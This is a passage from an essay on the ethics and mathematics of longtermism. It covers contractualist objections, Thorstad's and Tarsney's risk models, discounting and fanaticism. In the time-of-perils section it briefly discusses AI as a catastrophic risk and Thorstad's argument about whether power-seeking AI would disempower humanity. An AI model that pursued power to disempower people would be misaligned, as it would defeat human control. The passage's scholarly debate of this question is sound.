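The ex post view can be far too cautious. In *Longtermism and aggregation*, Curran (2025) considers a new flight path that would save many passengers time but create a tiny risk of a plane falling on the only inhabitant of a remote island. If the islander's complaint were treated as one of certain death, the flight path would be wrong no matter how small the risk. Curran concludes that ex post contractualists must discount each complaint by its improbability before comparing it with others.

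### The prevention programme against 1,000 patients

Suppose the country could instead spend the programme's $400 billion on treating 1,000 identified patients who would otherwise die, at $400 million each. The programme would prevent 5,000 times as many deaths in expectation. The table shows the strongest complaint against each choice. The middle row is for a version of the example in which people die independently of one another.

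| | If the patients go untreated | If the programme goes unfunded | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ex ante | Certain death | An extra 1 in 1,800 chance of death | Patients |
| Ex post, independent deaths | Certain death | Death, for about 5 million people | Programme |
| Ex post, a single catastrophe | Certain death | Death, discounted to 1/1,000 of its full strength | Patients |

If the deaths are independent, the programme would almost certainly save about 5 million people. Their complaints are as strong as the patients', so contractualists can favour the larger group without adding complaints together.

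A global catastrophe is different because it either happens or it doesn't. The programme has a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing one, which would save at least 5 billion people, and otherwise makes no difference to whether one happens. There is no outcome in which 5 million people die for lack of the programme. Curran argues that each potential victim therefore has only a heavily discounted complaint, even on the ex post view. Her own example compares ten patients with 100 million people who face a one-in-a-million risk of an AI catastrophe. Halving that risk would save 50 lives in expectation, but she argues that contractualists must treat the ten patients instead.

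*Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss* (2025) supports treating the two ex post cases, independent deaths and a possible catastrophe, differently. Contractualism concerns what we can justify to actual people, and the article distinguishes standpoints that we know belong to someone from those that may belong to nobody. If the deaths are independent, somebody will certainly die, but the catastrophe may never happen, in which case nobody occupies the standpoint of its victim.

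Many readers will take this result as a reason to reject contractualism. Curran accepts that it seems wrong for a government to neglect a volcano with a 0.05% chance of killing all 10 million people in a city to treat one patient. She replies that governments can justify a whole programme of disaster protection even if no single measure is likely to save anyone. If 6,000 separate measures each had a 0.05% chance of saving a city, there would be about a 95% chance that at least one would save a city.

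This reply does little to justify protection against global catastrophes. Even a policy that removed the entire risk, which is 1.85% a decade on Ord's estimates, would probably save nobody in that decade. The prevention programme's pandemic measures come closer to near certainty of saving someone. If they prevented a fifth of pandemics as bad as COVID-19, they would have about a 2% chance of stopping one within ten years and an 18% chance within a century. A contractualist who requires near certainty would have to justify them by the smaller outbreaks they might stop. Curran admits that this requirement is too strict, since it would rule out a disaster programme with a 70% chance of saving lives.

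### Letting some complaints add up

Partly aggregative views let complaints add up only when they are close enough in seriousness to the competing complaint. On these views, we should save ten people from quadriplegia rather than one from death, but no number of headaches outweighs a death.

Curran adapts a test from the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve. A smaller complaint counts against a larger one only if its holder could permissibly refuse to bear the smaller harm to spare someone else the larger. Suppose Harry sees a child choking on the far side of a road with poor visibility. Crossing carries a very small risk of death, but it would be wrong for him not to help. A tiny risk of death therefore fails the test against a near-certain death, and Curran concludes that even these views favour the ten patients over the AI research. It is less clear whether a risk of 1 in 1,800 is small enough to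 fail the test. That risk is over a thousand times larger than the one in Curran's example, and people may disagree about whether Harry would have to take it.

Mogensen thinks nobody should take seriously a rule that always puts one identified patient ahead of any number of people at risk, because it would favour the patient over a vaccination campaign that saved billions. Frick's view avoids this result. Heikkinen (2022) notes in *Strong longtermism and the challenge from anti-aggregative moral views* that Frick treats the strongest individual claim as only one of the things that make an act right, so a big enough difference in total lives can override it. A ratio of 5,000 to 1 might well be enough to justify the prevention programme, but the theory doesn't specify how big the difference must be.

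This kind of amendment gives some support to Fried (2012), who argues in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* that many contractualist principles are in effect forms of aggregation. She thinks the others work only in unusual cases and would rule out all action if applied to everyday conduct that carries some risk.

### People whose existence depends on the policy

The complaints considered so far come from people who exist whichever policy the government chooses. Complaints from future people raise the non-identity problem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* ranks among the most challenging in population ethics. As in the paralysis argument, small disruptions change who is born, so after a few generations a different policy would have produced different individuals. Suppose a country burns coal for another fifty years, and someone born in 2200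 has a hard life that is still worth living. They can't say a cleaner policy would have made them better off, because they would never have been born.

Contractualists have several replies. In *Who Can Be Wronged?* (2003), the philosopher Rahul Kumar argued that people can wrong someone without making them worse off, by failing to meet a standard of care owed to anyone in that position. The philosopher Corey Katz describes the general approach, in which principles concern types of people, such as children or strangers, whichever individuals turn out to fill those roles. On this view, people in 2200 could object that the country showed no regard for whoever would be alive then.

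In *Navigating Nonidentity*, Martin (2024) criticizes this approach for combining two ideas, that the objection belongs to the type itself and that it belongs to an individual who raises it as a member of the type. Martin argues that both versions conflict with central features of Scanlon's theory. The conflict is easiest to see in the first version, since a type is not a person to whom anyone owes a justification.

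Another reply is that future people can object to being badly off even if they are no worse off than they would otherwise have been. This reply is most convincing for someone whose life has so much suffering that it is not worth living. It is harder to apply to the person born in 2200, whose life is hard but good overall.

Curran's argument about weak complaints assumes that future people have the same kinds of claims as people alive today, so it doesn't depend on non-identity. She argues that these claims are usually weak because we can seldom change a distant person's prospects by much. A fund held in trust would be an exception, because it might reliably benefit later generations.

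### What is wrong with extinction?

Later generations will exist, and can have complaints about how we treated them, only if humanity continues. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns's *Contractualism and the Non-Identity Problem* (2016) argues that we owe justification to future people but not to merely possible people. On this view, if humanity goes extinct, the people who might have lived afterwards have no complaint about missing out on life, however happy their lives would have been.

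Finneron-Burns applied this view to extinction in *What's Wrong with Human Extinction?* (2017). She considered four reasons extinction might be wrong: it would prevent millions of births, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or early death, and harm them psychologically. She argued that contractualists can accept only the last two. A war that killed everyone would be a terrible wrong because of what it did to its victims. But if everyone freely decided not to have children, and nobody suffered from this, contractualists would have no objection to extinction.

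Kumar's approach has a similar gap. It can explain why we must take care of whoever comes after us, but if no one comes after us, there is no one we have failed to care for.

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler gives reasons for caring about humanity's survival that do not depend on the claims of possible people. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), he asks readers to imagine that they will live a normal lifespan but the Earth will be destroyed thirty days after they die. He expects that many people would lose interest in much of what they now do. A cancer researcher, for example, might see little point in work that would take decades to produce results. Scheffler concludes that the value we find in our activities depends more than we usually notice on other people living after us.

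*Why Worry About Future Generations?* (2018) groups the reasons to care about future generations under interest, love, valuation and reciprocity. We have an interest in a future that gives our projects meaning, and we love humanity and want it to flourish. Many things we value, such as music or science, survive only if people carry them on. Generations also have a kind of reciprocity, because later people will depend on us for their existence and we depend on them for much of the meaning in our lives.

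Scheffler's reasons give living people a complaint about extinction beyond the loss of their own remaining years, which Bostrom's model for existing people leaves out. They give weaker support for spending on the very distant future, because humanity's survival for another thousand years may matter to a researcher's sense of purpose nearly as much as its survival for a billion.

### From what is best to what we ought to do

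Longtermists can grant all this about complaints and reply that the future is simply too important for such limits to matter. Greaves and MacAskill's *stakes-sensitivity argument* is meant to take them from axiological strong longtermism, the claim about which options are best, to a claim about duty. It has two premises:

1. When the difference in value between options is very large, no serious side-constraint applies and personal prerogatives are comparatively minor, one ought to choose an option that is close to the best.
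2. The most important decisions people face today meet these conditions.

A personal prerogative is permission to give extra weight to one's own life and interests. If both premises are true, people ought to choose near-best options in these decisions. According to the axiological thesis, those options do the most for the far future. Together, these claims imply *deontic* strong longtermism.

The first premise is modest: it is compatible with the views that torture is always wrong and that parents are always permitted to save their own child. Greaves and MacAskill support it with wartime cases, in which people lose their ordinary freedom to enjoy luxuries or avoid danger. For the second premise, they point out that a donor who switches from a near-term charity to a long-term one breaks no side-constraint and may give up very little. Whole societies might have to give up more, but Greaves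 and MacAskill think no society today is close to whatever limit there may be on what morality can demand.

Mogensen uses the example of Jones to argue against the first premise. With enough viewers, the difference in value can be as large as we like, yet we should still free Jones. Heikkinen argues that the premise seems plausible only because its supporters usually choose cases where the individual claims on the winning side are at least as strong as those on the losing side. We may lie to save ten lives, but it doesn't follow that we may let one person die to prevent an astronomical number of broken fingernails.

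Heikkinen adds that extinction cases can also involve weighing many weak claims against a few strong ones. Even if coming into existence benefits a person, the benefit is plausibly smaller than that of escaping extreme poverty. Long-term projects also usually give each future person only a tiny chance of benefiting. On views that limit aggregation, it could be wrong to choose such a project over a strong present claim, even if the project would do the most good overall. Heikkinen thinks longtermists would do better to argue against these views than to try to accommodate them.

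In *Against a Moral Duty to Make the Future Go Best*, a chapter in the collection edited by Greaves and colleagues, Unruh argues against a general duty to do as much good as possible. She defends the view that duties to help are imperfect, meaning that people must help others often enough but have some freedom to choose whom to help and how. Her view has difficulty with cases where helping requires no sacrifice. If your finger is already resting on a button that will send a lifeguard to a drowning stranger, it seems wrong to refuse to press it because you would rather support music. A longtermist can also accept Unruh's account of duty and say that someone who wants to do more than the minimum still has good reason to choose the better option.

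Mogensen's main test of the argument uses the non-identity problem. In his example, Hiroko has an infection that will cause her child to be born blind if she conceives now. If she waits a year, she will have a different child, who will be sighted. Mogensen assumes that blindness lowers welfare, so it would be better if she waited, but he questions whether she has a duty to do so. She could permissibly have the blind child if her only alternative were to have no child, and she could permissibly have no child if her only alternative were to have the sighted one. Anyone who thinks she must choose the sighted child over the blind one has to explain why, and Mogensen finds the usual explanations unsatisfactory.

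He then supposes that the choice is repeated. If Hiroko may conceive without waiting once, she may presumably do so every time she faces the same choice. With enough repetitions, the total difference in value becomes arbitrarily large, but she still has no duty to wait. If this is right, even an enormous improvement in the average welfare of future people need not create a duty when it comes from different people being born.

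Mogensen's explanation is that some reasons can justify an act without requiring it. For example, you may break a lunch appointment to save a stranger at great risk to yourself, but you don't have to take the risk. Similarly, the happiness of a possible child may justify the burdens of having one without obliging anyone to have one. But Mogensen suggests that the misery of a life not worth living does give us a duty not to create such a life.

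### Would these objections cancel duties about climate change?

Greaves and MacAskill reply that the objections have implausible implications in other cases. A Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War, or a citizen deciding whether to vote, would make only a tiny difference to anyone else's prospects. If tiny expected benefits never count, they could not give either person a duty to act.

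Heikkinen replies that, on partly aggregative views, small benefits do count unless they compete with a much stronger claim. For example, you may have a duty to vote, but not if voting means leaving someone to die. Greaves and MacAskill themselves note that none of their examples involves giving up the chance to save many identified people. Heikkinen also points out that it is difficult on any theory to explain why an individual should contribute when one contribution makes almost no difference.

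Greaves and MacAskill's reply to Mogensen is stronger. Most of the expected damage from climate change will fall on people who are not yet born, and any serious climate policy will change who those people are. If the welfare of such people can't create duties, it can't give governments a duty to prevent most of that damage. Greaves and MacAskill think this conclusion is clearly wrong.

A defender of Mogensen's view could say that governments may still spend heavily on the climate, since the welfare of future people justifies the cost, and that harm to people alive today creates a duty to do at least some of that spending. This duty would be much smaller than most people think. Kumar's approach, if it withstands Martin's objections, allows a larger one, because there will almost certainly be people in 2200, and they can object to earlier generations' lack of care for whoever would be alive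 then. But that approach supports only duties to people who will exist, so a contractualist could accept a strong duty to limit climate change without accepting a duty to ensure that humanity survives.

### Fair burdens and the size of the budget

Contractualism gives clearer guidance on who should pay for safety than on how much to buy. If no patients compete for the money, most people would have little reason to object to the prevention programme, since it gives them protection worth more than it costs. But a household that had to skip meals to pay could reasonably reject a flat charge of $1,200 each, so the government would need to raise more from those who can afford it.

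To judge the permit, a contractualist compares one person who gains from it with one who bears the risk. At the pessimistic estimate, someone abroad faces a 1 in 1,800 chance of death and gains nothing. At $7 million per life, that risk is worth about $3,900, more than the $3,000 an inhabitant would lose if the regulator refused, so the regulator should refuse. On the ex ante view, the permit becomes acceptable when the chance of a catastrophe falls below 1 in 1,280, the same figure as in a cost-benefit analysis that counts only Americans. The number of foreigners at risk makes no difference, because a contractualist does not add their complaints together. The discounted ex post view is stricter and requires a chance below about 1 in 2,300, because the comparison is with people who would die if the catastrophe happened.

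Future generations matter most to a contractualist when a policy shapes the lives of people who will exist. If the prevention programme included permanent surveillance, everyone who later lived under it could object, and the government could not justify the surveillance merely by saying that the programme had made their existence more likely.

Extinction adds little to the case for spending because, judged ex ante, it is less than twice as bad for each living person as a global catastrophe. The same was true in the cost-benefit analysis. Scheffler's reasons would widen the gap, but a finance ministry could not use them to calculate by how much. If the strict ex ante rule applied to the whole budget, the programme would get nothing until there were no more identified patients to save, even at $400 million each.

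## How much preventing a catastrophe now adds to the far future

Contractualists give the prevention programme little credit for the generations that might follow, while longtermists base nearly their whole case on them. Their calculations assumed that if humanity survives, at least 10^14 more people will live. But surviving this century does not guarantee surviving the next. If every later century is as dangerous as this one, preventing a catastrophe now mostly means that humanity faces another soon afterwards, and the far future adds little to the case for prevention.

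### What one safer century is worth

David Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* starts from a simple model devised by Toby Ord. Every century that humanity completes has the same value v, and every century carries the same chance r of extinction. The chance of completing one century is 1 − r, the chance of completing two is (1 − r)², and so on, so the expected value of the future is

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

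Suppose a government cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later risks as they were. Humanity's chance of surviving the century rises by f × r. If it survives, the future is worth v/r, counting this century. The gain is therefore

f × r × v/r = f × v

The value of a given proportional cut in risk does not depend on the level of risk. If the risk is 20%, a 10% cut raises the chance of survival from 80% to 82%. The future is worth five centuries if humanity survives, so the gain is 0.02 × 5, or a tenth of a century. If the risk is 2%, the same cut raises the chance of survival by only 0.2 percentage points, but the future is worth 50 centuries, so the gain is again a tenth of a century.

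In this model, a higher risk does not strengthen the case for prevention, though longtermists often cite high risk when arguing for it. For cuts of equal absolute size, a higher risk weakens the case. Removing one percentage point of risk is worth half a century if the risk is 2%, but a twentieth of a century if it is 20%.

With 10 billion lives per century and a constant risk of 20%, the prevention programme would save about 500,000 future lives in expectation, compared with 1 billion in the earlier longtermist calculation. It would save ten times as many people alive today, 5 million. On the most pessimistic estimate, granting the risky permit would lose the same numbers of future and present lives. Since $1 trillion spent on bednets could save 250 million lives, a longtermist who compared the permit with that use of the money would now grant it at every estimate in the range.

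Later centuries may be worth more than this one, for example if humanity settles other planets. The table gives the value of a 10% cut in this century's risk at several rates of growth, in multiples of this century's value.

| How the value of a century grows | Constant risk of 20% | Constant risk of 0.2% |
|---|---|---|
| No growth | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| In proportion to time | 0.5 | 50 |
| With the square of time | 4.5 | 50,000 |
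| With the cube of time | 60 | 75 million |

If the value of each century grows over time, preventing a catastrophe now is worth more, but the increase is much larger for people who think the risk is low than for those who think it is high. Lowering the risk in every future century adds little value. If the risk is a constant 20% per century, permanently cutting it by a tenth, to 18%, adds as much value as five-ninths of a century.

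### The time of perils

Reducing the present risk is worth far more if the danger is temporary. Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 0.01% in every century after it. If humanity survives this century, it can expect to last another 10,000 centuries. Cutting the present risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, is therefore worth 0.02 × 10,000 = 200 centuries, or 2,000 times as much as before. The *time of perils* hypothesis, named after a phrase of the astronomer Carl Sagan, is that the risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there.

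The value of reducing risk depends on how long the dangerous period lasts and how high the risk is afterwards. The table shows the value in centuries of the same 10% cut, calculated with Thorstad's formula, when the risk during the dangerous period is 20% per century.

| Later risk per century | 1 dangerous century | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 20 | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
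| 0.01% | 200 | 160 | 82 | 27 | 3 |

Thorstad compares two people who each have a 20% chance of dying every day. One faces the danger for a weekend and will probably have a long life afterwards, so it makes sense to spend heavily on surviving the weekend. The other faces it for a year and will almost certainly die whatever they do, so it makes more sense to enjoy the time left.

A later risk of 0.01% per century, with 10 billion lives in each century, gives 10^14 future lives, which is Greaves and MacAskill's lowest figure. Using that figure with a high estimate of present risk therefore assumes something like the time of perils. If that assumption is right, the prevention programme is again worth 1 billion future lives, and prevention is worth more when present risk is higher. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 200 centuries if the risk is 20%, but only 20 centuries if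 it is 2%.

Sagan thought humanity was in danger because its power had grown faster than its wisdom. Ord hopes that humanity as a whole will acquire virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad replies that neither explains how gaining wisdom or these virtues would cut the risk by a factor of a thousand or more. Some countries already contain over 5% of the world's people, so a united world would have at most twenty times as many people to protect, and as much reason to act, as those countries do.

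An economic argument comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, who in 2020 modelled a society that divides its workers between producing goods and producing safety. Consumption raises the risk of extinction and safety work lowers it. As people get richer, they gain less from extra goods and have more to lose by dying, so they move workers and research into safety. Aschenbrenner proved that, under certain conditions, the best allocation makes the risk rise for a while and then fall towards zero. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for the hypothesis but raises three objections:

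- The dangers that worry pessimists most, such as engineered pathogens and AI, come from new technology more than from consumption.
- Safety research can create dangers of its own. A method for deflecting asteroids away from the Earth could also send one towards it.
- Societies may not choose the best allocation. Each country would prefer others to pay for the world's safety, and elections reward quick results.

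A commenter on Thorstad's original forum post, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, expects richer societies to keep spending on safety until any more would cost more than it is worth. This is plausible for dangers people can foresee, but the remaining risk could still be higher than 0.01% per century.

Settling space would protect humanity against disasters that strike one planet, such as asteroid impacts. But Ord estimates the risk from all natural causes at only about 1 in 10,000 per century, out of a total risk of one in six. A pathogen or a hostile AI could travel to Mars on the same ships as the settlers. Settlements many light years away would be better protected, but reaching them would take millennia.

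The researcher Carl Shulman combines several of these mechanisms in a 2022 comment reproduced on the EA Forum, a discussion site about doing the most good with limited resources. He argues that the risk will probably approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives. Wealth and technology would protect people from natural disasters, and cheap detection, barriers and sterilisation would also make them safer. He adds that AI systems that do what people intend could block those that don't, and could enforce treaties against weapons of mass destruction for billions of years.

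AI matters to both halves of the hypothesis because it may be both the greatest source of present danger and the most likely way to end that danger. Thorstad left the second possibility out of his original argument. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) disputes the first. He argues that a system may find power useful without pursuing it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, since it may also have other goals. Part of his evidence is that GPT-4o, a 2024 model, gave an answer rejecting the idea of giving everyone tumours to speed up cancer research. An older chatbot's answers about what it would do are weak evidence of how much more capable systems will behave.

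Evidence can help resolve part of this dispute. Researchers can test whether dangerous goals become rarer or more common as AI systems improve, and whether detection and vaccines are advancing faster than the tools for making pathogens. Economists can check whether countries spend a larger share of their income on preventing catastrophes as they grow richer. But the hypothesis also requires the risk to stay low for thousands of centuries, which a few decades of data can't establish.

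### Three alleged mistakes in longtermist calculations

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that published calculations usually rest on an unstated assumption of lasting safety. The first mistake he alleges is treating a reduction in cumulative risk over the whole future as a small change that people today could make. His example is Bostrom's estimate that lowering existential risk by 1 in 100 million is worth 100 million lives, if a billion people could live on Earth for another billion years.

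That period contains 10 million centuries. For humanity to have even a 1 in 100 million chance of surviving them all, the risk per century must be no more than about 1.8 in a million (Thorstad gives 1.6). That is roughly a hundred thousand times lower than the 15% to 20% that many longtermists estimate for this century. If the risk stayed at 20%, cutting it this century by 1 in 100 million would save about 50 lives rather than 100 million.

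Keeping the risk so low would also require people not yet born to cooperate. If one generation runs a 10% risk, a hundred thousand others would have to run no risk to bring the average down to one in a million. Each generation would suffer only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe, and none could punish a later one for carelessness.

The second alleged mistake is to ignore background risk, meaning all the dangers that a measure leaves in place. In 2017, Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the cost per year of life saved if $250 billion were spent to cut the risk of biological extinction by 1%. Using one of their three estimates of that risk, they put the cost at $18 to $50. The table shows Thorstad's corrections to that range.

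| How long the 1% cut lasts | Total risk of 1% per century | Total risk of 20% per century |
|---|---|---|
| For all time | $18 to $50 | $7,100 to $20,000 |
| This century only | $1,800 to $5,000 | $35,000 to $100,000 |

If the total risk is 20% and the reduction in risk lasts one century, biosecurity costs $250 to $1,000 per year of life saved, even on the highest of the three risk estimates. The best global health charities save a year of life for about $100, so biosecurity now looks much worse than they do. A rich country that pays $100,000 for a healthy year of life could still justify the spending on ordinary cost-benefit grounds, without appealing to a vast future.

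Third, Thorstad challenges the assumption that the future population will be as large as resources allow. Women had more than five children on average in 1965 and now have about 2.3. Many countries have long been below the rate of about two that keeps a population steady. Demographers expect the world population to peak by 2100 at no more than 11 or 12 billion. Michael Geruso and Dean Spears calculated that if fertility then settled at 1.66 children per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people would ever be born, even if no catastrophe occurred. With 30 billion future lives, the prevention programme would save about 300,000 in expectation. In that case, raising the birth rate could matter more than preventing extinction.

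Fertility might recover because groups that have many children make up a growing share of the population, or because technology makes parenthood easier. Thorstad answers that fertility is falling fast in those groups too, and that washing machines and shorter working hours did not stop the decline. He accepts that conscious machines could multiply in ways that people do not. Researchers can check the near-term forecasts against birth rates over the next few decades, but they can't use those rates to work out how many people or machines will want to live around other stars.

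### A modest chance of lasting safety

The main reply to Thorstad is that nobody can be sure the risk will stay high. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* supposes that there is only a 10% chance that a state of almost no risk is possible, and a 10% chance that humanity would reach it after escaping a catastrophe now. Prevention is then a hundredth as valuable as it would be if safety were guaranteed, but that reduction hardly matters to someone who expects 10^30 or more future lives.

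The same reasoning applies to Thorstad's own model. If there is a 1% chance that the risk will fall from 20% to 0.01% after this century, cutting this century's risk by 10% is worth about 2.1 centuries, 21 times what it would be worth if the risk were certain to stay at 20%. A 1% chance that the risk will fall to one in a million brings the value back to 200 centuries.

Averaging the possible risks first would hide this. Suppose the risk is the same every century, and is equally likely to be 20% or 0.01%. The chance of surviving 100 centuries is then about 50%, nearly all of it from the safer possibility. If the risk were instead the average of the two, about 10% per century, the chance would be 1 in 38,000.

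How much difference the reply makes depends on the size of the future. On the 10^14 figure, dividing the prevention programme's benefit by 100 reduces it from 1 billion future lives to 10 million, fewer than the 100 million that bednets would save. On the 10^18 figure, the programme still saves 100 billion lives after the same division.

*Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms* (Mathers, 2025) started a discussion in which several people gave versions of this reply. One contributor quoted Thorstad's answer from a podcast, which was that the longtermist case can survive losing a few zeros to each objection but may run out of zeros after accounting for all of them. Another contributor, Vasco Grilo, doubted that preventing extinction soon makes lasting safety more likely. In his view, the easiest way to avoid extinction in 2025 is to postpone it to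 2026, which leaves humanity almost as far from safety as before.

Grilo's objection applies to some measures more than others. Stopping one terrorist group may only delay a disaster, while a worldwide network that detects every new pathogen might remove a danger for as long as people maintain the network. Advocates of a measure should therefore explain how it makes later dangers smaller or easier to survive. Grilo said he knew of no quantitative model of this effect, and such a model would do more to settle the matter than another estimate of how many people could live in the galaxy.

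### How the effects of present action fade

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney asks whether the future's size makes up for our inability to predict it. He compares spending $1 million on health programmes in poor countries, which would add 10,000 years of healthy life, with spending it to make humanity slightly more likely to survive the next thousand years.

Any benefit from the second option lasts only until a "nullifying event" makes the earlier effort irrelevant. A later catastrophe might destroy humanity anyway, for example, or, if humanity had died out, another intelligent species might have replaced it. If such events happen at a yearly rate λ, the chance that none has happened after t years is e^(−λt). The expected value of the long-term option is

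p × ∫ [a + b × n(t)] × e^(−λt) dt

Here p is the increase in the chance of survival, a is the yearly value of civilisation on Earth, b is the yearly value of life around each settled star, and n(t) is the number of stars settled by time t. The period counted begins a thousand years from now and ends when the last stars burn out.

Tarsney chose most of his figures to be unfavourable to longtermism. He assumes that if humanity spent a thousand years devoting all its labour to survival, it would improve its chances by only one percentage point. $1 million buys enough of that effort to make p equal to 2 in 100 trillion. He also assumes that each star supports the equivalent of 300 million people and that settlers spread in all directions at a tenth of the speed of light. In a second version of the model, humanity stays on Earth for up to 500 million years. The table gives the value of the long-term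 option as a multiple of the health programmes' value.

| Yearly rate of nullifying events | Humanity settles space | Humanity stays on Earth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0003 | 0.00001 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.3 | 0.0001 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 33,000 | 0.001 |
| 1 in a million | 47 million | 0.01 |
| 1 in 100 million | 450 billion | 1.2 |

If humanity settles space, the long-term option is better when the rate is below about 1 in 7,400 a year, or 1.3% per century. If humanity stays on Earth, the rate must be below about 1 in 80 million a year. This second threshold is so low largely because Tarsney chose cautious values for the other figures. It rises to 0.6% a year if spending $1 million improves the chance of survival by 1 in 10 billion and civilisation becomes 100 times as valuable as it is today.

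Thorstad thinks the assumed pace of settlement is too fast. If each colony takes a thousand years to fill up before it sends ships to the next star, about five light years away, the rate has to be nearly ten times lower for the long-term option to be better. At a rate of one in a million, the long-term option is still far better.

Nobody knows the true rate, but averaging over the possibilities favours the long-term option. A 1 in 1,000 chance that humanity settles space and the rate is one in a million would alone make that option worth 47,000 times as much as the health programmes. Tarsney therefore concludes that longtermism looks robust for someone who simply maximises expected value, but that this result may depend on tiny probabilities of enormous gains.

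Better evidence about forecasting would help with the part of the problem that concerns our knowledge. Tarsney cites research showing that the accuracy of experts' political forecasts fell towards chance within about five years, and he knows of no collection of forecasts that look more than a century ahead. Historians could study how long the effects of deliberate attempts to change institutions lasted, counting the failures as well as the famous successes. Neither source covers a million years, so the estimate for the very long run would still depend on models.

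### What discounting does to distant benefits

Governments usually handle distant benefits with a discount rate, such as the 7% a year in Shulman and Thornley's cautious calculation. Economists often derive the rate from a formula named after the philosopher and economist Frank Ramsey:

discount rate = ρ + γ × g

The growth rate of consumption per person is g, and γ, as in Jones's models, measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. The remaining term, ρ, is the rate at which welfare itself counts for less the later it comes. If consumption per person grows by 2% a year, γ is 1 and ρ is 1%, the discount rate is 3%. Raising γ to 2 and ρ to 3% gives 7%. The table shows what a future benefit of $1 billion is worth today.

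| Discount rate | Benefit 100 years away | Benefit 500 years away |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $370 million | $6.9 million |
| 3% | $52 million | $380 |
| 7% | $1.2 million | 0.0002 cents |

At a 7% discount rate, a government would not spend one cent to give the people of the 26th century $1 billion. Whether that is reasonable depends on where the rate comes from. If later generations will be richer, the growth term is a good reason to discount money but not lives, because richer people would pay more to protect their lives.

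The term ρ combines pure time preference with the chance that nobody will be alive to enjoy the benefit. Longtermists set the first at zero, and many other philosophers also reject it, but even a strict utilitarian should count the second. *High risk, low reward* suggests that opponents of longtermism may need only the second. A constant 20% chance of extinction per century is equivalent to a discount rate of about 0.22% a year. At that rate, a benefit 500 years away keeps a third of its value, but one 10,000 years away keeps only about one part in 5 billion. A model like Thorstad's or Tarsney's, which already allows for extinction, would count the same risk twice if its discount rate also included it.

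Data on incomes and on how people save and insure themselves can improve estimates of g and γ. Estimates of the survival odds depend on the same evidence as the time of perils hypothesis. No observation can settle whether pure time preference is justified, although surveys can show how impatient people are.

### The Paradox of Doom

Extinction risk can also weaken the incentive to prevent extinction, by making people more impatient. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, separate each person's yearly chance of dying, m, from the yearly chance of human extinction, M. A purely selfish person gives next year's consumption a weight of (1 − m)(1 − M), so both risks reduce the weight in the same way. Someone who cares about their descendants as much as themselves, in a population of constant size, gives it a weight of 1 − M. Ordinary mortality drops out because children replace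 the people who die, but extinction risk remains because extinction would leave no descendants.

If people come to believe that M is higher, they discount the future more, and investments that pay off later become less attractive. If their estimate rises from 0.1% to 1% a year, the weight they give a benefit 100 years away falls from 90% to 37%. Growiec and Prettner argue that this heavier discounting makes it harder to persuade people to invest in preventing extinction, which makes extinction more likely still.

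They allow one exception. If people believe that a particular measure will lower the risk, they can approve it and reduce their discount rate at the same time. The prevention programme qualifies if voters believe it works. Nearly all the programme's benefits in a cost-benefit analysis arrive within a lifetime, so a slightly higher discount rate would not change the decision. The paradox is a bigger problem for slow investments whose effect on the risk is hard to see, such as building institutions that take decades to become useful.

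Growiec and Prettner derive the effect from a model and do not test it on people. An experiment could give some participants credible evidence of a higher extinction risk and measure whether they became less willing to save or to pay for prevention. A second group could receive the same evidence along with a remedy that seemed likely to work. If only the first group became less willing to pay, governments would have good reason to announce a danger and its remedy together.

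## Tiny probabilities, huge stakes and aversion to risk

Tarsney's model favours long-term work largely because of small chances that the future is enormous. People disagree about whether policy should depend on such chances. Suppose a government can either save 1,000 lives for certain or take a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10^18) lives. The gamble has an expected value of a million lives, a thousand times that of the sure option, but it will almost certainly save nobody. Many people think it would be wrong to take it.

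Fanaticism is the view that for any certain good, however large, and any probability, however small, some finite prize is big enough to make a gamble at that probability better than the certain good. Someone who takes a one-in-a-trillion gamble is not a fanatic if there are longer odds at which they would refuse any prize. Anyone who maximises expected value and sets no upper limit on value is a fanatic. Russell (*On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, 2021) also defines the view for disasters: for every bad outcome, some tiny chance of an extreme disaster is worse. A regulator who accepted this would put up with any certain loss to remove a tiny chance of something terrible enough.

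### A chain of attractive trades

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. He then offers 100 years with probability 0.999², and keeps offering trades that multiply the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Each trade seems worth making. After 50,000 trades, the ticket is good for 10^50,000 years, but the chance that it works is below 1 in 10^21, and the person dies that night.

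There are three ways to respond. The first is to accept every trade, which is fanatical, or "reckless" in Beckstead and Thomas's terms. The second is to refuse a trade, which requires holding that no increase in the prize could make up for a slightly smaller chance of winning it, a view they call timidity. The third is to deny that the last ticket is better than the first, even though each ticket is better than the one before.

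The chain doesn't settle the choice about the quintillion lives. Going from certainty to a one-in-a-trillion chance takes about 27,600 steps if each step cuts the probability by 0.1%. If the prize grows from 1,000 lives to a quintillion over those steps, it grows by only 0.125% each time. Someone could refuse such a trade out of ordinary caution. The argument is aimed at people who would refuse the gamble however large the prize.

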